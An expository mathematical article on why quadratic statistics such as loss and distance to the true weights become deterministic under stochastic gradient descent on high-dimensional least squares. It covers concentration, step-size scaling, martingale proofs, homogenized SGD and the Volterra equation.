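# Deterministic limits of quadratic statistics under stochastic gradient descent, and how to read bands across training runs

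## Stochastic gradient descent, quadratic statistics and the question of run-to-run spread

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a method for fitting the weights of a machine-learning model to data. At each step, it picks one example or a small batch at random and changes the weights to reduce the error there, instead of computing the error over the whole dataset. Two runs of the same training procedure with separate random draws therefore pass through and end at different weights. A run may randomly draw its initial weights, the order of the examples, or the data themselves, and a number called the seed fixes those draws. Any comparison between runs needs a statement of which draws the seed controls, since each adds its own variation.

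In many problems with a large number of weights, the error follows almost the same curve in every run. In *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022) trained a linear model on simulated data ten times at each of several problem sizes, and plotted the error over time with a shaded 80% interval for the ten runs. As the problem grows, the bands narrow to a single curve given by an equation with no randomness. This happens even though nothing in the training procedure obviously suppresses chance. Every step uses one randomly chosen example, the learning rate stays constant, and a larger problem involves more random choices.

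### Least squares and the SGD update

The plot concerns least squares, the problem of fitting a linear function to data. A dataset holds n examples, each with an input xᵢ (a list of d numbers) and a target yᵢ (one number). The model has d weights w and predicts the target as xᵢ·w, the sum of the input's entries multiplied by the matching weights. In simulations the targets usually come from some true weights w\* plus noise of variance σ², so that yᵢ = xᵢ·w\* + εᵢ. The training loss, or empirical risk, is half the average squared error over the dataset:

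L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (xᵢ·w − yᵢ)²

Many versions, the plotted one included, add a penalty on large weights, which statisticians call ridge regularization.

At step k, SGD picks an example i and applies the update

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − s (xᵢ·wₖ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where s is the step size, or learning rate. The bracket is a single number, the current prediction error on example i. The weights move along the direction of the input xᵢ, by a distance proportional to that error. Such a step can easily raise the loss on the remaining examples. Elliot Paquette (2023), in *High-dimensional limits of stochastic gradient descent*, mentions an argument for dropping "descent" from the name on these grounds.

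What a user of the model cares about is usually the population risk, half the expected squared error on a new example. If the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix K, it equals

P(w) = ½σ² + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ K (w − w\*)

How SGD treats this quantity depends on whether examples recur. One-pass SGD, also known as streaming or online SGD, uses each example once. Every step then brings fresh data, and the algorithm works directly on the population risk. Multi-pass SGD draws again and again from one fixed dataset. It works on the training loss, and the population risk can behave quite differently. (When it draws with replacement, n steps touch only about 63% of the examples, since some come up more than once.)

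One-pass training is easier to analyse because successive steps use independent data. As Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) point out in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, it suits problems in which n is much larger than d, but it poorly describes models with at least as many weights as examples. They also tested one-pass and multi-pass training on data not designed to be Gaussian, using a linear model on 6,000 random features of CIFAR-5M images. Single runs followed the predicted curves in both cases.

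In the 2022 plot, "mean squared error" is ½‖w − w\*‖², half the squared distance between the weights and the true weights. The term also often means the average squared error of the predictions, which the training loss and the population risk measure up to the factor ½. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the plotted quantity and the population risk differ only by the constant ½σ².

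### Quadratic statistics

All of these quantities have the same algebraic form. A quadratic statistic is a function of the weights that one can write as

q(w) = ½ wᵀTw + uᵀw + c

with a symmetric d × d matrix T, a vector u and a number c. None of the three may depend on which examples a run happens to pick, and their sizes must stay bounded as d grows. In the table, X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs and y is the list of targets.

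| Statistic | T | u | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared distance to the true weights | identity | −w\* | ½‖w\*‖² |
| Population risk | K | −Kw\* | ½(w\*ᵀKw\* + σ²) |
| Training loss | XᵀX/n | −Xᵀy/n | ‖y‖²/2n |

The error on a population with a different covariance is also a quadratic statistic, with that covariance in place of K. A theory of quadratic statistics can therefore cover models applied to data unlike their training data.

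Classification accuracy is not a quadratic statistic. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier that uses only the sign of x·w leaves its decisions, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged, but a quadratic function that never changes when w is doubled must be constant. The largest weight is not a quadratic statistic either, because its graph has a kink wherever one weight overtakes another, and polynomials have no kinks.

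A statistic that is not quadratic can still be stable across runs. With uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and labels that follow the sign of x·w\*, the population accuracy depends only on the angle between w and w\*. That angle is a function of two quadratic statistics, ‖w‖² and w·w\*, so the accuracy can be stable when they are. Quadratic statistics are not always stable, however. The square of one weight is quadratic, with a T that has a single non-zero entry, but it does not average over many coordinates. Paquette and colleagues therefore describe their conditions as requiring the statistic to depend on sufficiently many coordinates. Spread differs even among well-behaved statistics. In Paquette and colleagues' simulations, the expected risk varied more from run to run than the training loss did, including at large sizes.

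### Why a long random vector has a nearly fixed length

The simplest reason to expect agreement between runs has nothing to do with training. Suppose that v, the difference between the weights and the true weights, were a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance Λ. Rotating the axes to the eigenvectors of Λ makes the coordinates independent, and the squared length becomes

‖v‖² = λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + … + λ_d z_d²

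where the λ's are the eigenvalues of Λ and the z's are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each z² has mean 1. Its variance is E[z⁴] − 1, and the Wick rule, which expresses the expected product of four Gaussian numbers as a sum over the three ways of pairing them, gives E[z⁴] = 3. So each z² has variance 2, and adding up the terms yields

mean of ‖v‖² = tr(Λ),  variance of ‖v‖² = 2 tr(Λ²)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. If all directions have the same variance λ, the mean is dλ and the standard deviation is λ√(2d). The relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is then √(2/d). At d = 50 it is 20%, and the middle 80% of the values run from about 25% below the mean to 26% above it. At d = 3200 the relative spread is 2.5%, and the same range covers about 3% on either side.

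A random quantity concentrates if it lies close to one fixed value with high probability as the dimension grows. *SGD in the Large* (Paquette, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea and the law of large numbers to explain the behaviour of SGD. The deviations in individual coordinates do not shrink, but high and low ones offset each other in the sum. This requires many terms of comparable size. If a single eigenvalue dominates, the relative spread stays near √2, or 141%, however many other weights the model has. The largest coordinate of v also concentrates, but its relative spread shrinks far more slowly, like 1/log d.

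Two independent draws v and v′ have an expected squared distance of 2 tr(Λ), so they typically lie about √2 times as far from each other as either lies from the origin. Two models can thus have nearly equal errors and very different weights. This also limits what a theory of SGD can predict. The 2022 homogenization paper compares SGD with homogenized SGD, a continuous-time random process that is easier to solve. The statistics of the two processes match, but Paquette and colleagues expect that no way of pairing the processes would make their weights close.

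### Why the step size must shrink with the dimension

A statement about growing d needs a rule for what happens to the learning rate along the way, and only one scaling keeps the problem interesting. Take one-pass SGD with standard Gaussian inputs, and write R = ½‖w − w\*‖². The one-step calculation in the lecture notes *Convex Quadratics IV* gives, for a step of size s,

expected change in R = −2sR + s² [(d + 2)R + ½dσ²]

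The term −2sR is the progress that ordinary gradient descent would make. The other term is the increase caused by moving along one random input instead of the average direction. It has a factor of about d because the squared length of a standard Gaussian input is about d.

With a fixed s, the cost wins once d is large enough. At s = 0.01 and d = 3200, the expected R grows by at least 30% at every step. The tipping point lies near s = 2/d. If s shrinks much faster than 1/d, the cost becomes negligible beside the progress, and what remains is gradient descent without noise. Runs would agree in that limit too, but for the dull reason that the random choice of examples no longer matters. Setting s = γ/d, with a constant γ, keeps both terms at the same order:

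expected change in R ≈ (1/d) [−2γR + γ²(R + ½σ²)]

Each step now changes the error by order 1/d, so visible progress takes a number of steps proportional to d, and it is natural to measure training in scaled time, t = steps/d. The noise still raises the error through the γ² term, by an amount that the formula fixes, so a deterministic curve for SGD can differ from the curve for noiseless gradient descent. *Convex Quadratics IV* derives the same scaling from the loss at the end of training. With a constant step size s, the loss settles at a noise floor whose height above the minimum is proportional to s·d·σ², and a step size of γ/d keeps that height at constant order.

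Older convergence theory did not account for dimension. A classical result in the Robbins–Monro tradition guarantees convergence, under suitable conditions, for step-size schedules such as s = 1/k at step k. Elliot Paquette tried that schedule on a regression with d = 2000. Nearly a thousand of the first step sizes exceed 2/d, and the error explodes before it can fall; the vertical axis of his plot reaches 10⁴³. Dividing the schedule by d removes the explosion but leaves the risk practically constant over the same period, since the first td step sizes then sum to only about log(td)/d.

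The factor 1/d does not always appear explicitly. In *SGD in the Large*, the data matrix has entries of order 1 and the step is γ/n, which is of the same order as 1/d because n and d grow in proportion. Other papers rescale the inputs to length 1, which moves the factor into the data and leaves the learning rate as a constant, such as the 0.8 used for the narrowing bands.

### Dependent weights and accumulating errors

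The Gaussian calculation shows that runs can agree, but it assumes the weights are a fresh Gaussian vector with a known covariance, which is not true after many steps of SGD. Each update computes one prediction error from all d weights and uses it to change all d of them, so a single unusual example shifts the whole vector at once. In multi-pass training, the same example also returns later, when the weights already depend on it. Because of this dependence, fluctuations may not offset each other in a sum the way independent ones do.

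The difficulty grows with training time. Reaching t = 10 with d = 3200 takes 32,000 steps, and each step shifts the error by a partly random amount of order 1/d. If those random parts all had the same sign, they would add up to something of order td × 1/d = t, which does not shrink as d grows. If they behave like independent coin flips, their total is of order √(td)/d = √(t/d), about 0.06 in this example, and vanishes as d grows. A run that drifts above the common curve also makes larger prediction errors, and therefore larger moves, at every later step. A proof has to show that the random parts offset each other over time and that this feedback does not amplify what is left. Least squares makes this simpler because, as Paquette and colleagues observe of homogenized SGD, the coordinates interact nontrivially only through a single number, the training loss.

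### Origins of the theory

The idea of tracking a few summary numbers instead of all the weights came from statistical physics. In the mid-1990s Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* studied a two-layer "student" network that learns from a "teacher" network of similar design. They divided the learning rate by the number of inputs N, measured time as examples divided by N, and found that the inner products between the weight vectors obey a closed set of differential equations as N grows. Their shorter paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, calls these inner products order parameters and traces the approach to Biehl and Schwarze (1995). The order parameters that change during training are quadratic statistics of the student's weights. The equations relied on uncorrelated inputs and fresh examples. From 2021 a second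 line of work used random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices. That year Paquette and colleagues proved that the training loss of multi-pass SGD on least squares becomes deterministic for data whose distribution does not change under rotation. The 2022 papers relaxed that condition and extended the result to other quadratic statistics. By 2023 Courtney Paquette's *Hitting the High-D(imensional) Notes* presented a version for one-pass training that also covers logistic regression and phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from measurements without their signs.

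## The simplest case in full: uncorrelated Gaussian data

One-pass SGD on uncorrelated Gaussian inputs is simple enough to analyse from start to finish by hand, and *Convex Quadratics IV* does so. The input x has d independent standard Gaussian entries. The noise ε in the targets is Gaussian too, and the true weights w\* have length 1. The step size is γ/d. The initial weights are fixed, so the seed controls only the stream of examples. For such data the population risk, or loss for short, reduces to

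P(w) = ½σ² + ½‖w − w\*‖²

Its minimum, P\* = ½σ², comes from the noise in the targets, and no choice of weights can remove it.

### The expected change in one step

Let v = w − w\* be the error in the weights before a step. The prediction error on the new example is x·v − ε, so the update turns v into v − (γ/d)(x·v − ε)x. Expanding the squared length gives the exact change in the loss:

change in P = −(γ/d)(x·v − ε)(x·v) + (γ²/2d²)(x·v − ε)²‖x‖²

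The next task is to average this over the new example. Since x·v has mean zero and variance ‖v‖² and is independent of ε, the product (x·v − ε)(x·v) averages to ‖v‖². The other product contains (x·v)²‖x‖², which is easiest to average after rotating the axes so that v lies along the first one. Then (x·v)² = ‖v‖²z₁² and ‖x‖² = z₁² + … + z_d², with independent standard Gaussian z's. The average of z₁² times itself is 3, and z₁² times each of the d − 1 other squares averages to 1, so (x·v)²‖x‖² has mean (d + 2)‖v‖². The noise contributes another dσ². Substituting ‖v‖² = 2(P − P\*) and multiplying by d gives the one-step formula quoted earlier, now in terms of P:

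d × expected change in P = −2γ(P − P\*) + γ²P + (2γ²/d)(P − P\*)

(Paquette's lecture notes have half of the last term, a slip that makes no difference for large d.)

The weights enter the right-hand side only through P, so two weight vectors with the same loss have the same expected next loss, even if their errors point in different directions. Paquette calls such an evolution autonomous. The evolution is autonomous here because a standard Gaussian vector has the same distribution after any rotation, so the distribution of x·v depends only on the length of v.

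By symmetry, the whole probability distribution of the next loss, not just its mean, depends only on the current loss. A program could therefore simulate the loss curve of a model with a million weights without storing any of them. At each step it would draw three random numbers: the component of x along v, the squared length of the rest of x, and ε.

### The limiting equation

The expected change is linear in P, so the average loss over all possible runs obeys the same formula as the loss of one run. One step takes 1/d units of scaled time and changes the average by 1/d times a fixed function of the average, plus a correction of order 1/d². This is Euler's method, which solves a differential equation approximately by taking short straight steps. As d grows the steps shrink, and the average loss approaches the solution Ψ of

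Ψ′ = −2γ(Ψ − P\*) + γ²Ψ,  Ψ(0) = P(w₀)

For constant γ other than 2, the solution is

Ψ(t) = Ψ∞ + (Ψ(0) − Ψ∞) e^(−γ(2−γ)t),  Ψ∞ = σ²/(2 − γ)

For γ below 2, the loss decays exponentially at rate γ(2 − γ) to the noise floor Ψ∞, which exceeds the minimum P\* by γσ²/(2(2 − γ)). Under noiseless gradient descent, the loss would decay at rate 2γ to P\*. The random choice of examples lowers the decay rate by γ² and keeps the limiting loss above P\*.

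The decay is fastest at γ = 1, where the rate is 1, half that of noiseless gradient descent. The rate is symmetric around that point, so γ = 0.5 and γ = 1.5 both give 0.75, but the floor rises with γ over the whole range. A constant γ above 1 is therefore a poor choice, since 2 − γ gives the same speed and a lower floor. At γ = 2 the decay stops, and with noisy targets the loss climbs by 2σ² per unit of scaled time. Above 2 it grows exponentially. (At finite d the average loss becomes unstable slightly earlier, at γ = 2d/(d + 2).)

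Paquette's version of the equation also allows γ to vary with time. Minimising the right-hand side at each moment gives γ = (Ψ − P\*)/Ψ, the fraction of the current loss that training can still remove. This step size starts near 1 if the noise is small, and shrinks as the loss approaches P\*. There is then no floor, and late in training the excess loss falls roughly like σ²/(2t).

Bounds for a fixed dimension describe the curve much less precisely. *Convex Quadratics II*, an earlier part of the same lecture notes, proves that the expected excess loss is at most an exponentially decaying term plus a floor. For standard Gaussian inputs, the decaying term is e^(−γt)(d + 2)‖w₀ − w\*‖², which grows with the dimension. With d = 400, γ = 0.5 and an initial error of length 1, this term is about 244 at t = 1, while the true excess loss with σ = 0.1 is about 0.24. The bound's floor is accurate to within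 a factor of two, but the bound gives almost no information about the height of the curve early in training.

### A worked example

The simulations in *Convex Quadratics IV* use σ = 0.1 and start with all weights at zero. The initial loss is then ½(0.01 + 1) = 0.505, and the lowest possible loss is 0.005. With γ = 1 the solution becomes

Ψ(t) = 0.010 + 0.495 e^(−t)

which gives about 0.192 at t = 1 and settles at 0.010, twice the minimum. The table compares the three step-size constants used in the simulations.

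| Scaled time t | Ψ, γ = 0.5 | Ψ, γ = 1 | Ψ, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.192 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 0.0184 | 0.0133 | 0.0314 |
| 10 | 0.0069 | 0.0100 | 0.0203 |
| Floor | 0.0067 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |

The step size γ = 1 is ahead at t = 5, but the smaller step size is ahead by t = 10. These numbers do not depend on the dimension. In the simulations with γ = 1 at d = 50, 200 and 800, the median runs all follow the same curve, and the band containing the middle 80% of runs narrows around it roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

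### Why single runs follow the curve

The derivation of Ψ concerns the average over runs, which can follow a smooth curve even if no single run does. *Convex Quadratics IV* proves in four steps that the loss of a single run stays close to Ψ throughout scaled time from 0 to T.

It begins by splitting each change in the loss into its expected value, given everything that has happened so far, and a random deviation with mean zero. This is called the Doob decomposition. With the expected changes alone, the loss would follow an Euler approximation of Ψ. The deviations sum to a martingale M, which means that at any moment, the expected future value of M equals its current value.

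The surprise in a step is large compared with the expected change. At the start of the worked example with γ = 1, one step lowers the loss by 0.495/d on average, while the surprise has a standard deviation of about 0.71/d. When d is large, about 6% of steps at this stage raise the loss, and half do once the run has reached the floor. Single steps are mostly noise, and the loss curve is smooth only because the noise cancels over many steps.

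We now bound the variance of a surprise. In the exact formula for the change, γ/d multiplies (x·v)² − ε(x·v), whose mean square, 3‖v‖⁴ + σ²‖v‖², stays bounded as long as the loss does. The other part has the smaller factor γ²/2d², but it contains ‖x‖², which is about d, so it is also of order 1/d. The variance of one surprise is therefore at most C/d², where C depends on γ, σ and an upper bound on the loss, but not on d.

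The proof then adds up the surprises. They are not independent, because the typical size of each one depends on the loss that the run has reached. They are uncorrelated, however, since a surprise has mean zero whatever the earlier ones were. The variance of their total is therefore the sum of their variances. Reaching time T takes about Td steps, so the total variance is at most

Td × C/d² = CT/d

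and the typical size of M shrinks like 1/√d. With d = 400 in the example, the 400 surprises up to t = 1 have a total with a standard deviation of at most about 0.035. The expected changes lower the loss by about 0.31.

This bound covers M at one chosen time, but the claim is about the whole curve. Applying Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to bound the chance of a large deviation, at each step separately gives a bound of order 1/d per step, and summing over Td steps gives a total that does not shrink as d grows. Doob's maximal inequality avoids the sum. It bounds the mean of the largest M² during the run by four times the mean of M² at the end, which here gives at most 4CT/d. The proof uses the fact that after M first reaches some level, its later changes average to zero, so its expected final value is still that level. If many runs strayed far from zero, many would therefore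 also end far from zero, and the final variance limits how many can.

What remains is to limit how far the feedback between steps can amplify these errors. The slope of the right-hand side of the equation for Ψ is −γ(2 − γ). A gap between the run and the curve therefore alters the next expected change by about γ(2 − γ)/d times the gap. Let δ be the largest accumulated error from all other sources: the initial mismatch, the corrections that vanish as d grows, and the largest value of M. The gap at any step ℓ then satisfies

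gap(ℓ) ≤ δ + (γ(2 − γ)/d) × (sum of all earlier gaps)

Gronwall's inequality turns this into a bound of δ e^(γ(2−γ)T) on the largest gap. A quantity that starts at δ and grows by a factor of 1 + γ(2 − γ)/d per step grows by a factor of at most e^(γ(2−γ)T) over Td steps. This last factor does not depend on d, so the largest gap goes to zero as δ does.

The bound is very loose. At γ = 1 and T = 5 the factor is about 148, but errors do not grow this way. Because the slope is negative, a run above the curve has a larger expected decrease and returns towards it. Gronwall's inequality uses only the size of the feedback, not its sign, so the same argument also works in problems where the feedback pushes runs apart, as long as T is fixed.

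The proof appears circular, because C depends on a ceiling on the loss, while the proof is supposed to show that the loss stays near a bounded curve. The proof avoids this by setting the ceiling more than 1 above the highest point of Ψ and following a run only until its loss crosses that ceiling. Until then the bounds hold, and the run is very probably close to Ψ. A run at the ceiling would be more than 1 away from Ψ, so the probability of ever reaching it goes to zero.

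The resulting theorem holds for any fixed γ between 0 and 2, any fixed T and any fixed initial weights whose loss converges as d grows. The largest distance between P and Ψ from time 0 to T then goes to zero in probability. Paquette proves a general version by the same steps, for any fixed number of statistics whose expected changes depend, in the limit, only on their own current values.

Doob's inequality bounds the probability of a given deviation only by a term of order 1/d, so a few runs may still deviate when d is moderate. Collins–Woodfin and Paquette (2023) prove a stronger result in *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares*. Over any fixed interval of scaled time, every well-scaled quadratic statistic stays within about 1/√d of a non-random curve, up to a factor of a small power of d, except with a probability that falls faster than any power of 1/d. Their theorem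 also allows correlated inputs. For uncorrelated inputs, they credit the high-dimensional limit to earlier work by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The limit does not depend on the inputs being Gaussian, although that assumption shortens the calculation. Suppose the entries of x are independent, with mean zero, variance 1 and fourth moment κ, which is 3 for a Gaussian. A formula in *Convex Quadratics II* then implies that the factor d + 2 in the one-step calculation becomes d + κ − 1. For entries that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, κ is 1 and the factor is exactly d. The difference disappears in the limit, so the equation for Ψ stays the same.

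The size of the surprises depends more on the distribution. The mean of (x·v)⁴ is 3‖v‖⁴ + (κ − 3) Σᵢ vᵢ⁴. If the error is spread over many coordinates, the sum of fourth powers is small compared with ‖v‖⁴, and κ has little effect. If the whole error lies in one coordinate and the inputs are ±1, then (x·v)² always equals ‖v‖², and the main source of randomness in the first steps disappears.

Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, show that this pattern extends beyond least squares to one-pass training in models whose loss depends on the data only through a fixed number of projections. The limiting equations depend only on the mean and variance of the input noise, provided the initial and true weights have no unusually large coordinates. This condition matters because in phase retrieval a start aligned with one coordinate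 can lead to a different limiting curve. They also prove that the fluctuations around a fixed point of the equations can depend on further details of the distribution, even when the weights satisfy the condition. Calculations with Gaussian inputs therefore predict the common curve more reliably than they predict the spread around it.

### Equal losses, different weights

The loss depends only on the length of v, so agreement in loss leaves the direction of v open. Consider two runs that start from the same weights and use independent streams of data. Averaging the update shows that the expected error shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ/d per step, so after scaled time t it is about e^(−γt)v₀, where v₀ is the initial error. Since the runs are independent, the expected inner product of their errors v and v′ is the squared length of that average:

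E[v·v′] ≈ e^(−2γt) ‖v₀‖²

The squared length of each error decays more slowly, at rate γ(2 − γ), and levels off at the floor, so the initial direction that the runs share makes up a shrinking part of their errors. The next table gives the limiting values for the worked example with γ = 1. The cosine of the angle between the two errors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

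| Scaled time t | Squared error of each run | Cosine | Squared distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.374 | 0.36 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.13 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 0.0167 | 0.003 | 0.0333 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.000 | 0.0201 |

The runs start at the same point and move apart until about t = 0.7, when the squared distance between them peaks at 0.51. They come closer again only because both approach w\*. By t = 5 their errors are almost orthogonal, so the squared distance is about twice the squared error of each run. At finite d, the cosine between the errors still varies from pair to pair by an amount of order 1/√d, or about 0.05 at d = 400. The two loss curves stay nearly the same throughout.

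If the seed instead controls the initial weights and both runs see the same examples in the same order, the target noise cancels from the difference between their weights. Each step multiplies that difference by I − (γ/d)xxᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and its mean squared length decays to zero at rate γ(2 − γ). The two runs end up with the same weights, which keep moving around w\*. If the initial losses are equal, the loss curves look much alike in both experiments, so they do not show whether the weights agree.

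When the errors of several runs are unrelated, averaging the runs' weights reduces the error. The average of two orthogonal errors of equal length has half the squared length of either. For ten independent runs at the floor of the example, averaging the weights reduces the excess loss from 0.005 to 0.0005, while averaging the ten losses would leave it at 0.005. The gain is smaller early in training because the runs still share part of their initial error. At t = 1, averaging the weights of ten runs lowers the excess loss from 0.187 to about 0.080. *Parallelizing Stochastic Gradient Descent for Least Squares Regression* (2016) proves a bound with the same pattern for models trained separately on several machines. Averaging the models divides the part of the error due to noise by the number of machines.

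Averaging the weights over time within one run works for a similar reason, since the direction of the error keeps changing after the loss has settled. In a simulation in *Convex Quadratics II* with d = 20 and σ = 0.3, the loss of the latest weights stops improving at the noise floor, while the excess loss of the weights averaged over the second half of the run keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

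## Correlated data: homogenized SGD and the Volterra equation

The calculation for standard Gaussian inputs relied on all directions of the error being equivalent. Real inputs rarely have this symmetry. Neighbouring pixels in an image, for example, tend to be bright or dark together, so images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others.

Suppose now that the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and a general covariance matrix K, and keep the rest of the setup: fresh examples, fixed initial weights, a step size of γ/d and target noise of variance σ². The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of K are the variances of the inputs along its eigenvectors. With v = w − w\* as before, the loss is

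P(w) = ½σ² + ½ vᵀKv

With correlated data, large runs still follow a common curve, but the curve is harder to find because the current loss no longer determines the expected next loss.

### Why the loss alone is not enough

The Wick rule gives the average of (x·v)²xxᵀ as (vᵀKv)K + 2KvvᵀK. With it, *Convex Quadratics IV* derives the expected change in any quadratic statistic q(w) = ½wᵀTw + uᵀw + c over one step:

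d × expected change in q = −γ ∇q(w)ᵀKv + (γ²/d) P(w) tr(KT) + (γ²/d) vᵀKTKv

Here ∇q(w) = Tw + u is the gradient of q. The first term is the effect of moving along the average gradient Kv. The second comes from the randomness of the steps, which is proportional to the current loss and acts in all directions. Its trace sums d contributions and is usually of order d, which offsets the factor 1/d. The third term has no such sum, so it is of order 1/d.

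For the loss itself, T = K and the formula becomes

d × expected change in P = −γ vᵀK²v + (γ²/d) tr(K²) P + (γ²/d) vᵀK³v

(An earlier equation in the same notes omits the middle term, although that term is of the same order as the first.) When K is the identity, this is the formula from the uncorrelated case.

The difficulty is that vᵀK²v is not a function of the loss, so two runs with the same loss can have very different losses later. Suppose K has one eigenvalue of 1 and another of 0.1. An error of length 1 along the first eigenvector and an error of length √10 along the second both add 0.5 to the loss. The gradient term lowers the loss by γ/d per step in the first case and by a tenth of that in the second.

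One might track vᵀK²v as a second statistic, but its expected change involves vᵀK³v. In general, writing qₘ = ½vᵀKᵐv and leaving out the terms of order 1/d,

d × expected change in qₘ ≈ −2γ qₘ₊₁ + (γ²/d) tr(Kᵐ⁺¹) P

Each statistic depends on the next one, and the chain stops early only if K has few distinct eigenvalues. If it has r of them, Kʳ⁺¹ is a linear combination of K, …, Kʳ, so r statistics are enough. Collins–Woodfin and Paquette point out that the theory of Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath already covers covariances with a bounded number of distinct eigenvalues. If all d eigenvalues differ, the number of statistics grows with the dimension, and the earlier proof no longer applies because it handles a fixed number.

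### Matching means and covariances

The way around this is to replace SGD with a simpler random process that has the same expected changes. In one step, the weights move by −(γ/d)Kv on average, and the covariance of the move is

(γ²/d²) (2P(w)K + KvvᵀK)

Moment matching is a standard heuristic that approximates SGD by a continuous-time process whose Gaussian increments have the same mean and covariance per unit of time. One unit of scaled time contains d steps, so the process should have drift −γKv = −γ∇P and noise covariance (γ²/d)(2PK + KvvᵀK) per unit of time.

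Homogenized SGD keeps the drift and the first part of the noise. Its weights W follow the stochastic differential equation

dW = −γ ∇P(W) dt + γ √(2P(W)K/d) dB

where B is a d-dimensional Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments are independent and Gaussian. Over a short time h, W moves by −γ∇P(W)h plus a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance (2γ²h/d)P(W)K. No individual examples appear in the equation. The data enter only through K, w\* and σ.

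The discarded part, KvvᵀK, has rank one, so it adds noise only along Kv. It is not small in that direction, where it doubles the variance if the inputs are uncorrelated and the targets noiseless. But the retained part acts in d directions, and its total variance per unit of time is (2γ²/d)P tr(K), which is normally of order 1. The total for the discarded part is (γ²/d)‖Kv‖², which is of order 1/d.

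The effect on a quadratic statistic is equally small. Itô's formula, the chain rule for such processes, gives an expected rate of change of q under homogenized SGD that contains exactly the first two terms of the formula for SGD. Over a scaled time T, the missing third term contributes an amount of order T/d. Keeping the rank-one noise would restore only half of this term, because the other half comes from the square of the average step, which vanishes in continuous time. This comparison assumes that tr(KT) is of order d. If a handful of eigenvalues account for nearly all the variance, tr(K²)/d is itself of order 1/d, and the discarded term is no longer negligible by comparison.

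Diffusion approximations of SGD existed long before homogenized SGD, but they usually fix the dimension and let the learning rate γ go to zero. In that limit the noise disappears, leaving gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent. Homogenized SGD does not need γ to vanish. Paquette and colleagues compared it with the usual approximation, the stochastic modified equation, which matches the full covariance of the steps. The existing comparison theorem for that equation guaranteed accuracy only over a time window that shrinks as the problem grows.

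### What the two processes share

SGD and homogenized SGD match in their quadratic statistics, but their weight vectors stay a distance of order 1 apart. A single weight is still about the same in both processes, because w₁ is a quadratic statistic with T = 0 and its random part is only of order 1/√d. Across d weights, differences of this size add up to a distance of order 1. The match is of little use for a weight that is itself of size 1/√d, since the error can be as large as the weight.

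The second-order Taylor expansion of a quadratic statistic q is exact. The change in q over a step therefore contains only linear and quadratic terms in the step, so its average depends only on the step's mean and covariance. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, find the same for least squares on a fixed dataset, and show that SGD and its diffusion approximation have different limits outside linear regression.

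The noise in homogenized SGD is also independent of the examples that SGD sees. If two independent random numbers are almost always close to each other, neither can vary much. So a proof that the statistics of the two processes agree also proves that the statistics of each process concentrate.

Homogenized SGD gives the right centre for a band of runs but can give the wrong width, because its fluctuations can differ in size from those of SGD. Collins–Woodfin and Paquette describe their result as a law of large numbers for the risks, which does not give the fluctuations. In the earlier example with uncorrelated inputs, γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, random deviations in the loss initially build up variance at a rate of about 0.50/d per unit of scaled time under SGD, compared with about 1.01/d under homogenized SGD. The rate is lower under SGD because the squared length of each step is also random, and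 here its effect partly cancels the random variation in the progress the step makes.

### The Volterra equation

Homogenized SGD still has d coordinates, but they are easy to separate. Rotate the axes to the eigenvectors of K, and let aᵢ(t) be the expected squared error along the i-th of them. If Ψ(t) is the expected loss, Itô's formula gives

aᵢ′ = −2γλᵢ aᵢ + (2γ²/d) λᵢ Ψ

The first term is the decay under gradient flow, and the second is the variance that the noise adds. The d equations interact only through Ψ. *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues, 2023) uses a system of this kind, with one set of equations per eigenvector, and extends it to some non-linear models.

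For a given Ψ, each equation has an explicit solution:

aᵢ(t) = cᵢ² e^(−2γλᵢt) + (2γ²λᵢ/d) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2γλᵢ(t−s)) Ψ(s) ds

where cᵢ is the component of the initial error along the i-th eigenvector. The loss is ½σ² + ½ Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ, so multiplying by ½λᵢ and summing leaves one equation for Ψ alone:

Ψ(t) = F(t) + ∫₀ᵗ m(t − s) Ψ(s) ds

F(t) = ½σ² + ½ Σᵢ λᵢ cᵢ² e^(−2γλᵢt)

m(t) = (γ²/d) tr(K² e^(−2γKt)) = (γ²/d) Σᵢ λᵢ² e^(−2γλᵢt)

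This is a Volterra equation, an integral equation in which the present value depends on a weighted sum of past values. F is the loss of noiseless gradient flow from the same starting point, and m is the memory kernel. At time s, the random choice of examples adds variance in proportion to the loss Ψ(s), which gradient flow then gradually removes. The variance remaining at time t adds m(t − s)Ψ(s) to the loss per unit of time around s. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), which applies the same type of equation to models of several sizes, describes the kernel as the excess risk due to one unit of SGD noise.

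In the uncorrelated case, m(t) = γ²e^(−2γt), and differentiating the Volterra equation gives back the earlier differential equation for Ψ. That equation depends only on the current loss, because noise decays at the same rate in every direction and the current loss determines the total noise. When the eigenvalues are unequal, much of the recent noise will decay quickly, while old noise survives mainly in directions with small eigenvalues, where decay is slow. How fast the remaining noise decays then depends on when it was added, so the equation has to include the history of the loss.

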